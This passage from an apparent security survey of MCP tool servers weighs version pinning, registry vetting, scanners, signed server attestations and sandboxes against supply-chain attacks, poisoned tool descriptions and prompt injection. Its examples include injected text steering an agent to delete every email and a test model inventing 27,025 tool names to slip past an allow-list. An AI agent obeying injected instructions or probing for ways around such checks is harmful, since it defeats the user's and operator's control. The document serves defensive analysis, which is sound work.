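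Freezing a server's code keeps out fixes as well as malicious changes. In one frozen server, 40 packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. Unless someone does this for each frozen server, it will slowly become easier to attack.

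How much pinning helps depends on how quickly others discover a malicious release. The bad versions of Nx were available for a few hours and the bad Nx Console extension for 11 minutes, so someone who updated a few days late would have avoided both. The event-stream attack went unreported for weeks, so a short delay would have helped much less. A user who had pinned an early version of `postmark-mcp` would have been safe until she updated. Pinning would not have helped users of the fake cryptocurrency servers if the version they pinned was already malicious.

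Docker (2025) does part of this work for users by tying every server it builds for its catalogue to a specific version of the source code, so each release can be traced to its source. But Corelight's experience shows that the same source can produce different programs if a build fetches its dependencies afresh. Users can't pin remote servers at all.

### What registries and scanners check

Pinning a server to one version helps only if that version is safe, and public registries often do little to check. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. Only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

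*Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX Security contributed to The Hacker News, describes the company's later survey of 15,465 listed servers, which shared 5,095 host names. About 15.6% of the names led to machines outside the United States. That matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but a server's location doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. Another 2.3% of the names no longer led anywhere. Six of those were on expired domains that anyone could register for between $4 and $12 a year.

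A buyer of such a domain would receive calls from any agent still set up to use the old server. The user approved an address but had no say in who would later own it. Six is a small number out of 5,095, and the survey doesn't show how many agents still called those servers. It recorded the servers' locations but not their behaviour, so its size isn't evidence of widespread malicious behaviour.

Automatic scanners could in principle check far more servers than people can. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated 120 malicious servers covering 12 kinds of attack. A scanner from Invariant Labs caught 4, all through their poisoned tool descriptions. Other scanners flag too many servers. *Rethinking MCP Security*, a July 2026 study of 64,611 servers, found that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of them as risky and that the warnings were unreliable. Warnings on nearly every server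 don't help developers choose between them. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) compares the study's result with those of his own scanner, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

Scanners that read source code can examine what a tool does as well as how its author describes it. *Agent Smith in Action* applied this method to 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Source scans can't confirm what a remote server does, because the operator may run different code from what is in the public repository.

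Outsiders often can't read a remote server's tool descriptions. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried 179 addresses from two registries in June 2025 and reached 76 servers. Of these, 63 (82.9%) required a login before listing their tools. Only seven could be scanned, and the scanner found no problems in them, but seven is too few to draw conclusions about the rest. The logins protect users' records, but a company may have to hand over credentials before it can inspect a server's tools.

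Sohail also found that 65 of the 76 servers (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network. The sum of the squares of each provider's share, a common measure of concentration, was 0.736 out of a maximum of 1. US competition authorities have treated values above 0.25 as highly concentrated. An outage or compromise at Cloudflare could affect many tool servers at once, however carefully users had chosen them.

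Cloudflare's exact share depends heavily on the sample. Smithery, a commercial registry, supplied 56 of the 76 servers and hosted all of them under one domain. At least 9 of the 20 servers from the official registry were also on Cloudflare, so its share there was still substantial but may have been closer to half. The data are also well over a year old.

### What a signed statement about a server establishes

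*Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes that a remote server publish a small signed document about itself. The document gives the server's identity, its publisher, and the most sensitive level of data it may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted". A host would use it as follows:

1. *Find the signer.* The host looks up the signing key in a list that the host's operator fixed in advance.
2. *Check the signature.* The key must still be valid, the operator must trust it to vouch for the stated level, and the signature must match the document.
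3. *Check the use.* The level must be high enough for the data. If the document names particular web addresses, the server must be at one of them.
4. *Check the tool.* The host refuses any tool that isn't on the operator's own list for that server, whatever the server offers.

The host repeats these checks when the agent calls a tool. In the proposal's example, an operator lets an agent search Gmail and write drafts. If injected text leads the agent to try to delete every message, the host refuses the call before it reaches Google. Google publishes no signed document of this kind, so the operator approves its server with a locally signed entry.

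During tests, a language model invented 27,025 different tool names to get past the list, and the host refused them all, as expected of a check that accepts only exact matches. This shows that the software works as designed, but not how many real attacks the design would prevent.

A valid document shows that someone the operator trusts has vouched for a server with this identity, but not that the server's code is safe or is still the code the signer examined. The document contains a version number but no fingerprint of the code or the tool descriptions, so whoever runs the server could change both without invalidating the signature. A document has no expiry date of its own, and the design has no online way to revoke one.

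The proposal relies on a separate monitor to detect later changes by comparing each new list of tools with the first. The comparison could reveal a rewritten description or a new argument, but not a change like the one in `postmark-mcp`, where the same tool began to do something extra. The list of permitted tools wouldn't prevent that either, because it would have to include the tool that sends email.

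### What a sandbox can and cannot contain

A sandbox restricts a local server even if every earlier check failed to notice that it was malicious. The operating system or a container refuses certain operations, whatever the server's code attempts. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends these limits:

- *Files.* The server can't change any files except in named folders.
- *Network.* It can connect only to approved addresses.
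- *Resources.* It can use only a set amount of processor time, memory and disk space.

A thief can steal a password just by reading it, so Huang and colleagues, who studied file access by local servers, limited what a server could read as well as what it could change. Their sandbox for a repository server let it read and change the project's folder. Outside that folder, the server could read only its own program, its dependencies and the system files it needed, and it could change nothing. In Bühler and colleagues' system, each server starts with no privileges and receives only those that its published list declares and the user approves.

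A sandbox also leaves the user with fewer decisions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Users may then give the remaining prompts more attention. But if the sandbox's limits are too wide, the host will approve harmful actions without asking anyone.

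A sandbox does less to prevent misuse of a token. Suppose the developer runs a local repository server in a sandbox that permits connections only to her code host. The server needs her token to do its work. The code host checks the token and its scopes but doesn't apply the sandbox's limits, so a malicious server could edit or delete any code that the token covers.

The server might also send data out through the permitted connection. The malicious Nx script published stolen secrets in a new repository in the victim's own GitHub account, and a rule that allowed connections to GitHub would not have prevented that step. A program outside the sandbox could hold the token and add it only to approved requests, so the server would never have a copy to steal. However, the rules for approving requests would still have to distinguish useful edits from harmful ones.

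When someone uses a copy of the token elsewhere, as in the Drift and Vercel thefts, the requests never pass through the sandbox. Only the service that accepts the token can limit or revoke it.

### Controls for each route

The table matches these controls to the four routes by which authority passes between tools and servers.

| Control | Local server inherits the user's account | Remote server holds tokens | One server's text steers calls to another | Permitted call returns new authority |
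| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Can refuse the launch, but doesn't limit the running program | Can refuse the connection, but not each later use of the token | Can stop a call if the user notices what is wrong | Covers the request, but not what arrives |
| Pinning | Prevents unexpected code changes if it includes dependencies | Unavailable to the user | Fixes a local server's built-in descriptions, but not issues or emails | No effect |
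| Vetting and attestation | Can exclude some bad servers | Can identify the server, but doesn't limit its tokens | A list of permitted tools can remove dangerous calls | A list can remove tools that create accounts or machines |
| Sandbox | Limits files, network and resources | No effect on the operator | Limits what a misused local tool can reach | Limits only resources inside it |

A list of permitted tools would be the most useful of these controls for the developer's three remote servers. Like Wei and Xiong's grants, it could block edits but would have to allow reading the private code and posting comments. A prompt before each comment would then help only if she recognized private material in the text.

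New authority is a problem for all these controls because they apply only to things that exist when the user sets them up. For example, the developer's sandbox doesn't extend to a machine that an agent rents from a cloud provider, so she would still need the second decision in Zhu and Wang's design.
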